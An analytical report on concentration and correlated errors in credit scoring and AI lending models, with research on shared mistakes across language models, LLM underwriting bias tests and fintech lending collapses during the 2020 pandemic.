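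If many lenders pick the higher score, their errors all run in the same direction, which is when shared mispricing is harmful. Until October 2026, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before pricing a loan, which would have more than offset the overstatement in this example. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now use one pricing grid for both scores. FHFA expects the newer models to predict default better and promises safeguards where needed. Better prediction would shrink each score's error, and therefore the gain from picking the higher one.

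### What a concentration index misses

Economists often measure dependence on a few suppliers with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares. With shares in percent, a single supplier gives an index of 10,000, and two equal suppliers give 50² + 50², or 5,000. In merger cases, US authorities have treated markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

When Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted only Classic FICO, the index for credit scores on the mortgages sold to them was 10,000. When VantageScore had a 6% share, the index was 94² + 6², or 8,872. If VantageScore's share in October was exactly 20%, the index fell to 80² + 20², or 6,800. By this measure, the market became much less concentrated in a few months.

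But the index treats any two suppliers as completely separate. VantageScore is a joint venture whose owners include Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, and both its score and FICO's draw on those three bureaus' files. VantageScore gives lenders a different formula and seller from FICO, but most of the data are the same.

The ten-lender example shows how much this matters. There, the variance of the system's error was r + (1 − r)/10, where r was the share of the error variance that all lenders had in common. The 1/10 is the concentration index for ten equal suppliers, with shares written as fractions. For any set of market shares, the variance is:

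r + (1 − r)H

Here H is the index divided by 10,000. The formula assumes that every supplier's error has a variance of 1 and that any two suppliers' errors have correlation r. Only the second term depends on how lenders divide their business.

| Shares of the two scores | Index | System error, unrelated errors | System error, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 94% and 6% | 8,872 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
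| 80% and 20% | 6,800 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 50% and 50% | 5,000 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The last two columns give the standard deviation of the system's error. An even split between two vendors halves the index, but it cuts the standard deviation by 29% if their errors are unrelated and by only 5% if r = 0.8, a value used only as an illustration. If the two vendors train their models on identical data and make identical errors, r is 1 and having two vendors gives no protection against a shared error.

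The overlap could also grow while the index stays the same. Classic FICO uses a snapshot of a borrower's debts, whereas VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T also track how balances change over time. Once FICO 10T replaces Classic FICO, the two competitors' scores may be more alike than they are now, even if each has half the market.

The index also understates risk when lenders need several suppliers at once. If every loan needs files from all three credit bureaus, an outage at any one of them can hold up the whole market. Yet three bureaus that each sell a third of the files have an index of 3,333, far lower than that of a single supplier. The lower figure would correctly indicate less risk if each lender chose one bureau.

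### Two programs and two guarantors

The market for mortgage underwriting software is also highly concentrated. According to Fannie Mae's *2025 Annual Housing Activities Report*, lenders use its Desktop Underwriter program to evaluate a "substantial majority" of the home loans the company buys. Freddie Mac has its own program, Loan Product Advisor. A lender can't easily replace either program with a competitor's, because lenders also use each one to check whether a loan is eligible for purchase by the company that runs it.

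Fannie Mae's *Lender Letter LL-2026-06* (2026) announced that Desktop Underwriter would accept VantageScore for every application under its current version. A lender can therefore switch to this second score and still rely on the same program, including any mistakes in its rules.

If such a mistake makes risky loans look safe, however, the lenders may not bear most of the losses. Fannie Mae packages the mortgages it buys into securities and guarantees them. A lender that has sold a loan that looked sound has usually passed on the risk of default, so the losses would build up at Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. Trouble at one or two guarantors is therefore more plausible in this market than many lenders failing together, and the number of lenders using a program is a poor guide to how many would fail because of it. Trouble at the guarantors would still be serious, since the US government had to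 take control of both companies in September 2008.

Shared models are a more direct threat to lenders that keep their loans, as banks typically do with much of their card and business lending. These lenders are freer to choose a model because they have no outside buyer to satisfy.

### AI lending vendors

Upstart and Zest AI are among the better-known companies that supply American lenders with AI credit models. Upstart's partner banks and credit unions use its model to assess applicants, so they may make the same errors, apart from differences in their rules and cut-offs. Zest AI fits a separate model to each client's circumstances, though its clients share a method and perhaps some bureau data. Counting each vendor's customers would not show this difference.

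The number of lenders using a supplier is also a poor measure of how much credit depends on it. Suppose 200 small lenders each use one vendor's model for $50 million of loans. The total is $10 billion, which may be less than a single large bank has lent using a model it built itself. The share of lending that depends on a supplier therefore matters more to systemic risk than the number of lenders. The failure of many small lenders could still badly hurt the towns they serve, where customers might have few alternatives.

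Models trained on payment records could become a new layer that lenders share. A bank can train a foundation model on its customers' transactions, and the model learns patterns in spending and income much as a language model learns patterns in text. If the bank keeps the model to itself, it may make lenders less alike, since no competitor has the same records. If a card network trained a model on payments from many banks and sold it to all of them, it would make lenders more alike. A lender that fitted its own PD formula on top would appear to have its own model but could still inherit the network model's errors.

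### Widespread use, but less in credit decisions

Adoption surveys count a bank as an AI user whether it has automated its lending or given its programmers a coding assistant, so a high adoption rate doesn't mean that AI decides most loans. The consultancy iason, summarizing a speech from the European Central Bank (ECB), reports that a large majority of the banks under ECB supervision use AI, for purposes that include credit scoring, fraud detection and internal operations. The ECB is concerned that these banks depend on a few AI providers outside the European Union.

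Surveys of AI use can greatly overstate how many lenders share a model. Suppose that of 100 banks, 90 use AI, 30 of those use it in credit decisions, and 10 of the 30 buy the same vendor's model. A survey of AI use alone would give a figure of 90%, but only 10% of the banks share a model. Many of the other 20 that use AI in credit decisions may have built their own gradient-boosting models, which count as AI but aren't shared.

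International comparisons are even harder. The Financial Stability Board surveyed authorities in early 2025 and found that they defined AI in very different ways and that most of their data collection was voluntary for firms. Reported adoption can therefore rise because the definition was broadened or because a different group of firms answered.

The Board concluded in October 2025 that financial firms were adopting generative AI cautiously and apparently making little use of it so far for critical functions. On 1 April 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI, such as agents, in ways that pose systemic risk, but that the risk could rise rapidly as adoption grows (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*). These assessments support the view that shared AI models add little harm for now, but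 they are less reassuring about lending in general, because the older scores that lenders share don't count as advanced AI.

By July, the Committee's concern had shifted towards attacks and outages. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes a significant increase in cyber and operational risk from frontier AI, which can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Banks that do not use AI in lending are also exposed to this risk.

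Financial firms that use generative AI have few suppliers to choose from. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe an informal survey that the consortium's members, who come from banks and technology firms, conducted among their professional contacts. The answers pointed to concentration in both models and computing power, with limited alternatives. They also suggested that firms relied more on models accessed through a supplier's online service than on models they host themselves. A survey of contacts can't measure market shares reliably, but its findings are consistent with the high cost of building large models.

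The Financial Stability Board describes changes that could raise or lower supplier concentration. New companies have released capable open-weight models at lower cost, which gives banks more choice. But large technology companies increasingly supply both the models and the computing power to run them. A bank that buys from two model developers may still depend on one company's data centers.

### Nineteen days without two models

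In June 2026 a US government order provided an unplanned test of how easily customers can replace an advanced model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order, received on 12 June, required the company to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

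Europeans saw the episode as a warning about their dependence on the United States. Il Sole 24 Ore quotes Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, calling it "a clear reminder of Europe's profound vulnerability" in AI. But American customers lost the models too, so being in the supplier's country did not protect them. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (message reproduced in Willison, 2026). The suspension had lasted about 19 days.

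This was a fairly easy test for lenders. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a bank could switch to one of them without changing supplier. Anthropic also said that other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could match the capability that had worried the government. Fable 5 had launched for general use only on 9 June, so banks had had just three days to build it into anything important.

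The Bank of England's July report, finalized on 26 June, two weeks into the suspension, found that British banks were still lending to households and businesses. Lending data arrive with a delay, so this is only weak evidence about the suspension's effects, but it fits the assessment that advanced AI did not yet have a critical role in credit.

The same order would be much more disruptive if lenders used the suspended model to estimate PDs, because a substitute that is available within minutes can take months to validate. A bank that uses a language model to draft memos can switch to another and have staff check the first few results. If the model reads income from pay slips and passes it to a scoring formula, the bank must check that the replacement reads the same documents the same way, because small differences can move applicants across the cut-off. If the model estimates PD itself, the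 bank can test a replacement on old loans straight away, but testing it on new loans takes a year.

Losing a vendor can also leave the market more concentrated. Suppose three vendors have 40%, 30% and 30% of the market, for an index of 3,400. If the largest becomes unavailable and all its customers move to the same competitor, the shares become 70% and 30%, and the index rises to 5,800. Each bank's backup plan may be sensible on its own, but if all the plans name the same vendor, more banks will depend on a single vendor during the emergency than before it.

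## Do shared parts make lenders' decisions agree?

You can't tell from a list of suppliers how often lenders make the same mistakes, because banks that build on the same language model can refuse different people and banks with no supplier in common can refuse the same ones. Researchers have often measured this kind of overlap with exam questions, job applications and speech recordings, but less often with loans.

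### Counting shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so it is more useful to ask how often they are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The two models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

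Suppose 1,000 people who would default apply to two lenders, and each lender wrongly approves 10% of them. If the lenders' errors are unrelated, both approve 10 of the same people. This overlap rises to 42 at a correlation of 0.36, and to 100 if the errors are identical.

Gorbett and Shaham work for Capital One, a large American card lender, but their experiment used factual claims rather than borrowers. They used simple classifiers to infer the judgments of 15 open-weight models from the models' internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% within a family. With a second type of classifier, the share was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

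In the loan example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the number of defaulters whom both lenders approve from 42 to 33. Cutting both lenders' error rates from 10% to 8% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would have the same effect. A lender that switches to a less accurate model for the sake of variety could therefore share more mistakes with its competitor than before.

### Training on the same data

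Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether models that share parts fail the same people. Using one of their datasets, which covers 1,000 German loans, they trained one model to predict whether a loan was good or bad and another to predict whether it exceeded a certain size. They trained both models on the same loans in one version of the test, and each on its own random sample of the records in the other. They then divided the rate at which both models were wrong about the same person by the rate expected from chance.

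Across three datasets and four types of model, including gradient boosting, models trained on the same records generally shared more errors than models trained on separate records. Individual error rates were almost the same in both cases, so testing each model alone would not have revealed the difference. The gap in shared errors closed as the training sets grew, because large random samples from one population contain much the same information. Two big lenders with similar customers might therefore get very similar models even if no customer appears in both training sets.

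Sharing a foundation model had less predictable effects. In tests on photographs, models built on the foundation model CLIP shared fewer errors than models trained only on the photographs for the task. Bommasani and colleagues, who had expected the opposite, suggest that CLIP's much broader training kept the models from learning the quirks of a small dataset.

The overlap in errors also depended on how the researchers adapted the foundation model, for both images and text. Errors overlapped more when they left the foundation model unchanged and fitted a simple formula to its output than when they retrained the whole model. But in the text tests, a method that left 99.92% of the original parameters unchanged produced about as much overlap as full retraining. The fraction of a model that two lenders share is therefore a poor guide to how similar their errors will be. A bank that fits its own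 PD formula to the output of a shared payments model would be using the method that produced more overlap.

These experiments may understate the overlap between lenders. The paired models predicted different things about each person, whereas competing lenders all try to predict whether the person will repay.

### Competing vendors' products

Vendors that build their products separately can still fail the same people. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied nine commercial AI systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They compared three systems on each of three tasks, using 11 datasets in all. The table shows one dataset for each task. Its third column is the product of the three systems' error rates, which is how often all three would fail if their errors were independent.

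| Task | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong if errors were unrelated | All three wrong in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing spoken commands | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Recognizing emotions in faces | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Judging whether a text is positive | 8%, 10%, 12% | 0.09% | 3.9% |

All three systems often failed together on about half of the cases where the best system failed. A person whom the best system failed therefore had a roughly even chance that at least one of the other two would work.

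Later improvements did little for people whom every system had misjudged. On average, these cases made up 27% of the mistakes an improving system could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. If credit models improve in the same way, a better model will mostly help borrowers whom some competitor already judges correctly.

Toups and colleagues also compared dermatologists with models that diagnose skin disease, and found that the doctors got the same cases right and wrong as each other more often than the models did. This fits Hedden and Raghavan's point that the realistic alternative to a shared model is rarely a set of independent judgments.

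### Different companies, same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models, since overtaken by newer ones. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

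On the first leaderboard, agreement between two models was only about 2 percentage points higher if they came from the same company, but about 13.5 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the second leaderboard, however, sharing a company added 6.6 points, sharing an underlying architecture added 7.6, and high accuracy added about 5. Supplier lists can also miss close similarities. A model from Google and one from the company Writer had no publicly stated connection, but gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

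Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also accounts for the probability a model assigns to each answer. According to Kim and colleagues, Goel's group also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which 20 firms used language models to rank real résumés, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. That figure would have been 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, and 75% if they had all used the same model for the same job. Using a variety of models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would have caused, but exclusion was still far more common than under random rankings. Some of the excluded applicants were probably unsuited to the job.

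The simulation also showed why firms might accept more correlated errors. When each firm used one of the newest models, exclusion was somewhat higher than when firms chose models at random, but the firms hired better-qualified people.

More recent models still tend to make errors on the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a smaller group of 15 models, errors on a mix of tests had an average correlation of 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38, so choosing a different provider barely reduced the correlation.

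All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Chen predicted a rate of only 2.3% from the correlations between pairs of models, using the Gaussian copula, the formula that banks and rating agencies used for mortgage securities before 2008. An error in the answer key would make every model look wrong, and with only 17 such problems, even a few errors would noticeably inflate the 5.2% rate.

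Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail on the same borrower. Suppose three lenders assess the same 100 good borrowers. Each lender wrongly rejects 10, and each pair of lenders has four of these rejections in common. All three lenders might reject the same four people, or each pair might share a different four, so that no borrower is rejected by all three. The error rates and correlations are the same in both cases, but only the first involves systemic exclusion.

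It is also unclear which differences between models make them fail separately. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They measured how much structure two models' answers had in common by testing how well a computer could compress them together. Pairs with less in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks tested. The link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 between structural difference and shared errors after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Once the researchers had accounted for structure, differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors.

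### Hard cases or shared blind spots

These comparisons depend on how much agreement to expect from independent models. If some questions are hard for every model, models will fail on them together even if they have no parts in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed the data from Kim and colleagues' two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. The excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models a strongly positive correlation became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.

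Adjusting for difficulty creates another problem, because researchers have to infer which cases are hard from the models' mistakes. Jo and colleagues show this with 57 models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, a task similar in form to credit scoring. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees. When the researchers looked only at the forests, the errors did not seem correlated. The correlation emerged as they added other kinds of model, which disagreed with the forests about some of the apparently hard cases. If lenders all use similar models, researchers can mistake a shared flaw in the models for a group of people who are hard to assess.

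Suppose every lender misjudges seasonal workers, either because no credit file can predict their income or because all the lenders' training data includes too few of them. A different kind of model or dataset would help only in the second case. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, but it makes little difference to the immediate threat to financial stability, because the lenders lose the same amount in the same year either way.

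### Errors in estimates

Estimating PD requires a lender to produce a number rather than choose among answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Two models' errors had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 when the analysis limited the influence of extreme cases. Models from the same family did not make detectably more similar errors than models from different families. At a correlation of 0.65, averaging 15 equally accurate models would reduce the typical error by only 18%, compared with 74% if the errors were independent.

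*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined probability forecasts by GPT-4o and by versions of Claude and Gemini. Across 568 questions, the average correlation between pairs of models' errors was 0.77. The paper cites earlier research in which the correlation between human forecasters' errors was typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

Correlations like these are difficult to interpret when the outcome is partly luck. Suppose every borrower in a group has a true PD of 5%, and two lenders estimate it with unrelated errors that have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. When a borrower defaults, both estimates look far too low, and when a borrower repays, both look slightly too high. Measured against these outcomes, the two lenders' errors have a correlation of 0.99, even though their errors in estimating the PD are unrelated.

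Part of the 0.77 may have the same cause. The human comparison would also be more informative if people had answered the same questions. For credit, it is better to compare estimates with default rates across large groups of loans, because most of the luck averages out. With 10,000 similar loans, the correlation in this example falls to about 0.01 if each lender's error is the same for the whole group and borrowers default independently.

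### Equally accurate models that disagree

Models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examined models within 1% of the best available performance at predicting violent reoffending. For 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people in the data, at least two of these models made conflicting predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) applies the idea to risk estimates, so it is more relevant to probabilities of default. One of its measures is the range of predictions that competing models can give for the same person.

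High multiplicity figures measure how much models could disagree, and real disagreement may be much smaller. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that the number of equally good models matters less than how far their predictions overlap. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) finds that standard training often fails to produce different models unless developers deliberately aim for them. According to a published summary of *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt's study of 50 language models, the models are similar but changing the prompt produces some variety.

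In credit, people near the cut-off are the most likely to get different decisions. Suppose an applicant's true score is exactly at the cut-off of two lenders, and each lender's score differs from the true one by a bell-curve error. The chance that one lender approves the applicant and the other refuses is:

arccos(r)/π

Here r is the correlation between the two errors. The chance is 50% if the errors are unrelated, 20% at r = 0.8, and 10% at r = 0.95. So even when lenders use very similar models, some borderline applicants rejected by one lender can be approved by another.

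When lenders disagree about the same applicant, this protects individuals more than it protects the financial system. Two lenders that trained their models on years with few defaults can disagree about which borrowers are risky and still both expect too few defaults in total. A study that found frequent disagreement would therefore ease concerns about the same people being rejected by every lender, but it would provide little evidence about whether lenders misprice risk in the same way.

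### Language models as mortgage underwriters

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open-weight language models 8,373 real American mortgage applications that lenders had refused in 2023. All the applications came from neighborhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Each model received every application twice, once with its real neighborhood and once with a mostly white neighborhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances were identical in both versions.

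Three of the four models refused the version from the minority neighborhood significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones. A version of that model adapted for finance refused 50.4% and 37.3% for the same group. A model from another developer, Mistral, had almost no gap. Both Llama models had their widest gaps in New York, which suggests that the adapted model inherited a weakness from the original model, but the evidence is weak because there is only one such pair.

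The study measured how each model responded to the neighborhood, which doesn't show how often two models refused the same applicant. If the two Llama models reviewed the same applications and refused 54.7% and 50.4% of them, the share refused by both could be anywhere from 5.1% to 50.4%.

The results also provide little evidence about correlated errors in PD estimates. The models' inputs included applicants' incomes, debts and loan amounts relative to the property's value, but no credit scores. Lenders had refused all the applications, so there were no repayment records to compare with the models' decisions.

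A lender can't count on its own instructions to remove a weakness already in a model. When Agarwal and colleagues told the models to ignore the neighborhood or to avoid bias, the gaps did not consistently narrow and sometimes widened. The models' stated reasons for refusals also matched the lenders' actual reasons poorly, so these models were not simply reproducing the lenders' existing methods.

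Another test, in which the applicant's name was the only clue to race, found no gap in how the models treated applicants. For *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), who work at the Bank of England but wrote in a personal capacity, created 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that were identical except for names associated with Black or white Americans. They mainly studied Google's Gemma 3 and repeated their core tests on Llama-3.1-8B and a Qwen model.

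But when the researchers altered the models' internal activity directly, information about race could still change their decisions. In Gemma, the changes had a strong effect in one direction and little in the other, and in Qwen the pattern was reversed. Two models can therefore make the same decisions in a test for different internal reasons, and might disagree in cases the test doesn't cover. The Llama results also show that a model can pass a test based on names and fail one based on neighborhoods.

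Lenders using the same model could reach different decisions if they present the data to it differently. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) tested ten language models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States, presenting the same facts in several formats, including computer code, lists and ordinary sentences. The format significantly affected how well the models predicted loan decisions or loan quality. With the default format and no examples to learn from, none of the ten beat logistic regression, and many did no better than a rule that approved or refused everyone. Two models that approve nearly everyone will agree on nearly every applicant, even if they have learned different things about borrowers.

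Those models are now old. Tripathy and Buckmann also report that language models usually perform worse than established credit models on tabular data, and that lenders don't normally use them alone to assess credit risk. They think lenders are more likely to use language models to extract information from text for a conventional model to combine with other data. If so, the most relevant question is whether different language models misread the same documents. The tests with factual questions suggest that they sometimes would, even if they came from different developers.

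### What the "algorithmic coupling" study observed

None of these experiments compares competing lenders' live credit models on the same applicants. The wide spread in IRB banks' risk weights suggests that their models estimate different levels of risk, but the models' errors could still be correlated.

*The Innovation Tax*, the 2026 paper on "algorithmic coupling", uses data from real banks and concludes that AI is synchronizing the largest American banks. It counts a bank as having adopted generative AI if the bank's regulatory filings mention terms such as "ChatGPT" or "large language model". The list also includes "digital transformation" and "robo-advisor", which don't necessarily involve generative AI. The outcomes it measures are banks' returns on assets and on equity.

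The main evidence for coupling is that a bank tended to be more profitable when similar banks mentioned AI. The estimated effect of a one-unit increase in similar banks' adoption on return on equity was about 0.7 percentage points for all banks and 3.1 for large ones. The main analysis treats banks as similar if they have about the same total assets. The paper adjusts for events that affect every bank in a given quarter, but large banks also share customers and markets that small banks don't have. Anything that raised large banks' profits while they were starting to mention AI could produce the same result.

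Even if AI adoption did cause the increase, higher profits at similar banks would not show that the banks' credit decisions had become more alike. Banks could learn from one another how to cut costs with AI and still use different models for lending. The paper has no data on loan decisions, PD estimates or which vendors the banks use. It acknowledges that its data do not directly show how similar the banks' models are, and relies on industry reports that banks use much the same language models.

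The paper's separate test of cause and effect covers only 10 banks that mentioned AI and 36 that did not. It estimates that adopting AI lowered return on equity by about 4.3 percentage points, possibly because AI was expensive to introduce, but it doesn't test whether banks became more alike. The paper also doesn't explain why its main estimates list 24,270 observations when it has profit figures for only 13,777 combinations of bank and quarter, or why the separate estimates for large and small banks each list the same 24,270. The paper's results could occur even if the banks' credit models had nothing in common.

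## Does model-based lending swing more with the economy?

Lenders can share many errors about individual borrowers and still lend steadily. Whether their lending is procyclical depends on how much their decisions change with the economy. Those changes don't come only from the credit model, because a lender can also move its approval cut-off or run out of money to lend.

Suppose applicants' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 660 and a standard deviation of 40, and a lender approves everyone above 640. On the invented scorecard from earlier, every additional 20 points doubles the odds of repayment. A recession then halves everyone's odds, which has the same effect as subtracting 20 points from every score.

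| What happens at the lender | Share of applicants approved |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't register the recession | 69% |
| The model lowers every score by 20 points | 50% |
| The lender also raises its cut-off by 20 points | 31% |
| The lender runs out of money | 0% |

In the first row, where lending looks steadiest, the lender is taking about twice the risk it has charged for. If it finds out only when borrowers stop paying, it may go straight from the first row to the last. A model that reacts late can therefore make lending more volatile, as can one that reacts too strongly.

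### Online lenders in March 2020

Online lending to small American businesses stopped suddenly at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?*, Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2021) used daily records from a platform that forwards each application to several fintech lenders (companies that lend online without taking deposits). They estimate that fintech lenders made about 5% of US small-business loans by value in 2019, and that the platform handled about a tenth of that fintech lending.

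The collapse happened despite strong demand. In March 2020, 7,470 businesses completed applications, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and their owners had a higher average FICO score (671, up from 652). But an applicant's chance of getting at least one offer fell from 48% at the start of the month to 14% at the end. Lenders still typically answered within a day, so the extra work hadn't overwhelmed them.

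Ben-David and colleagues compared two explanations. Lenders might have decided that the pandemic made some borrowers too risky, in which case they would be expected to refuse the most exposed applicants, charge others more and cut back gradually. Or they might have run out of money. Fintech lenders mostly borrow against the loans they have made or sell them to investors, and if too many borrowers miss payments, their funding contracts can cut off further funding. A lender that loses its funding has to stop lending altogether.

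In their 2022 revision, they concluded that the main problem was lenders' shortage of money to lend. The typical lender approved applicants at its usual rate and then suddenly stopped. Offers fell by about the same proportion for applicants who would have been likely to get a loan in January as for those who wouldn't. Restaurants did worse than other businesses, and a state lockdown lowered the chance of an offer by about 5 percentage points, but these effects explained little of the total fall. Interest rates on new offers barely rose until the last week of March.

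The lenders with the riskiest customers generally stopped lending first, which would be expected if missed payments were cutting off their funding. The platform sent each application to an average of 5.5 lenders, so Ben-David and colleagues could also compare how different lenders treated the same business. Before the crisis, lenders with riskier customers were more willing to make an offer. After 12 March, that difference disappeared.

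Funding markets were in trouble. At OnDeck, a large fintech lender, the share of loans with overdue payments rose from 7.6% at the end of 2019 to 22% three months later. Another lender, Kabbage, had financed loans by selling notes to investors. The safest notes fell from just above their face value of 100 to 72 in early April, and the next safest traded at about 6. By July the next safest were back at 90, so investors had probably panicked about more than the loans.

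### A funding failure or a model failure?

In *Models behaving badly*, a version of the study released four years after the first, Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025) report that loan offers fell to less than a tenth of their peak. They now explain the collapse differently, arguing that lenders kept using their existing models without adjusting for the pandemic, then recognized that the models were inadequate and stopped.

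Much of the evidence is the same in both versions. Loan terms hardly changed with an applicant's exposure to the pandemic, and lenders did not shift credit towards people with high FICO scores. In the 2022 version, these findings were evidence that lenders were reacting to a shortage of money rather than to risk, but in the 2025 version they were evidence that the models weren't responding to risk when they should have been.

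The earlier version acknowledged that a lender that suddenly judges every loan too uncertain looks just like one that has no money. It favored the funding explanation because more cautious lenders were still making offers to businesses that riskier lenders turned down. But the models could also explain that pattern, because if they fail worst on risky borrowers, the lenders that specialize in those borrowers have reason to lose confidence first. Ben-David and colleagues are also cautious in the later version, calling the risk of a badly calibrated model the "likely" reason for the halt.

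Lenders' internal records could help settle the question:

| Record | If the money ran out | If the lender stopped trusting its model |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and unused credit on the day it stopped | Little, or a contract blocked its use | Enough to keep lending |
| Recent missed payments compared with the forecast | Close to a limit in the funding contract | Far above the forecast, with funding still available |
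| Conditions for restarting | New funding, with the same model | A revised model, even if funding was always available |
| Other lenders with the same model but secure funding | They keep lending | They stop too |

The two failures can also be connected. A lender whose model underestimates defaults will breach the limits in its funding contracts sooner, so a model error can look like a funding shortage in the records. But lenders with accurate, completely different models could all stop lending in the same week if they depended on the same investors. The study doesn't show that the lenders on the platform shared a credit model, so their simultaneous exit isn't evidence of a monoculture.

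Banks seem to have kept lending to small businesses in early 2020, though the evidence is mixed. A Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City survey found that banks' approval rates for these businesses were unchanged in the first quarter, and that lending to them was higher than a year earlier. But Ben-David and colleagues also cite an index from the lending platform biz2credit on which approval rates fell about as much at large banks as at alternative lenders, a group that probably includes many fintechs, and much less at small banks. In March 2020, the rate was 44% lower than a year earlier at large banks, 47% lower at alternative lenders and 21% lower at small banks.

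### Car loans that software approved

Funding is less of a complication when one lender uses both software and people. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compares the two in US car loans. At the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, the chance that software would approve a loan without human review jumped at certain FICO scores, such as 720 at Nissan. Borrowers just above and just below these scores were otherwise similar, so comparing them helps to isolate the effect of automation.

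Before the pandemic, loans that software approved and loans that people approved defaulted about equally often. Afterwards, Khoei estimates, the automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely within three years. These estimates are large compared with the group's overall three-year default rate of 2.7%. They are scaled up because crossing one of the thresholds raised the chance of automated approval by only about 8 points on average. The implied gap in defaults between loans on either side of a threshold was roughly 1 point after three years.

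The human lenders tightened credit. Compared with the automated loans, theirs became smaller and shorter and covered less of the car's value. Khoei suggests that they discounted credit scores that government support had temporarily inflated and considered likely layoffs, while the software could not adjust until new repayment data arrived. Human judgment was therefore more procyclical than the software at first. The software kept credit flowing at the start of a slump, as borrowers would want, but more of its loans defaulted later.

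The gap narrowed over the following years, which Khoei attributes to lenders updating their models. The end of the pandemic's unusual conditions might have had the same effect. Automated loans also carried higher interest rates after the pandemic began, which may have caused some of the extra defaults.

Khoei found a similar pattern when comparing whole lenders. One-year default rates rose by 1.2 percentage points more at fully automated lenders than at those that also used people, and the extra defaults were concentrated among borrowers with low incomes and low credit scores. This supports the idea that models fail worst on risky borrowers and weakens the case that funding alone explains what happened in March 2020. Khoei notes that car lenders often use scoring formulas from outside companies, but doesn't identify which lenders used the same one. Many of the automated systems may be fairly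 simple sets of rules, so the results apply more to automation than to AI specifically.

### A Chinese lender after a change in the rules

Machine learning performed better in a study of a Chinese fintech company. On 17 November 2017, China's central bank published draft rules restricting the funding of online lenders, and credit became harder to get. The company's default rate rose by about 3 percentage points by the end of December. In *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?*, Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested how well the company's score had predicted which borrowers would default.

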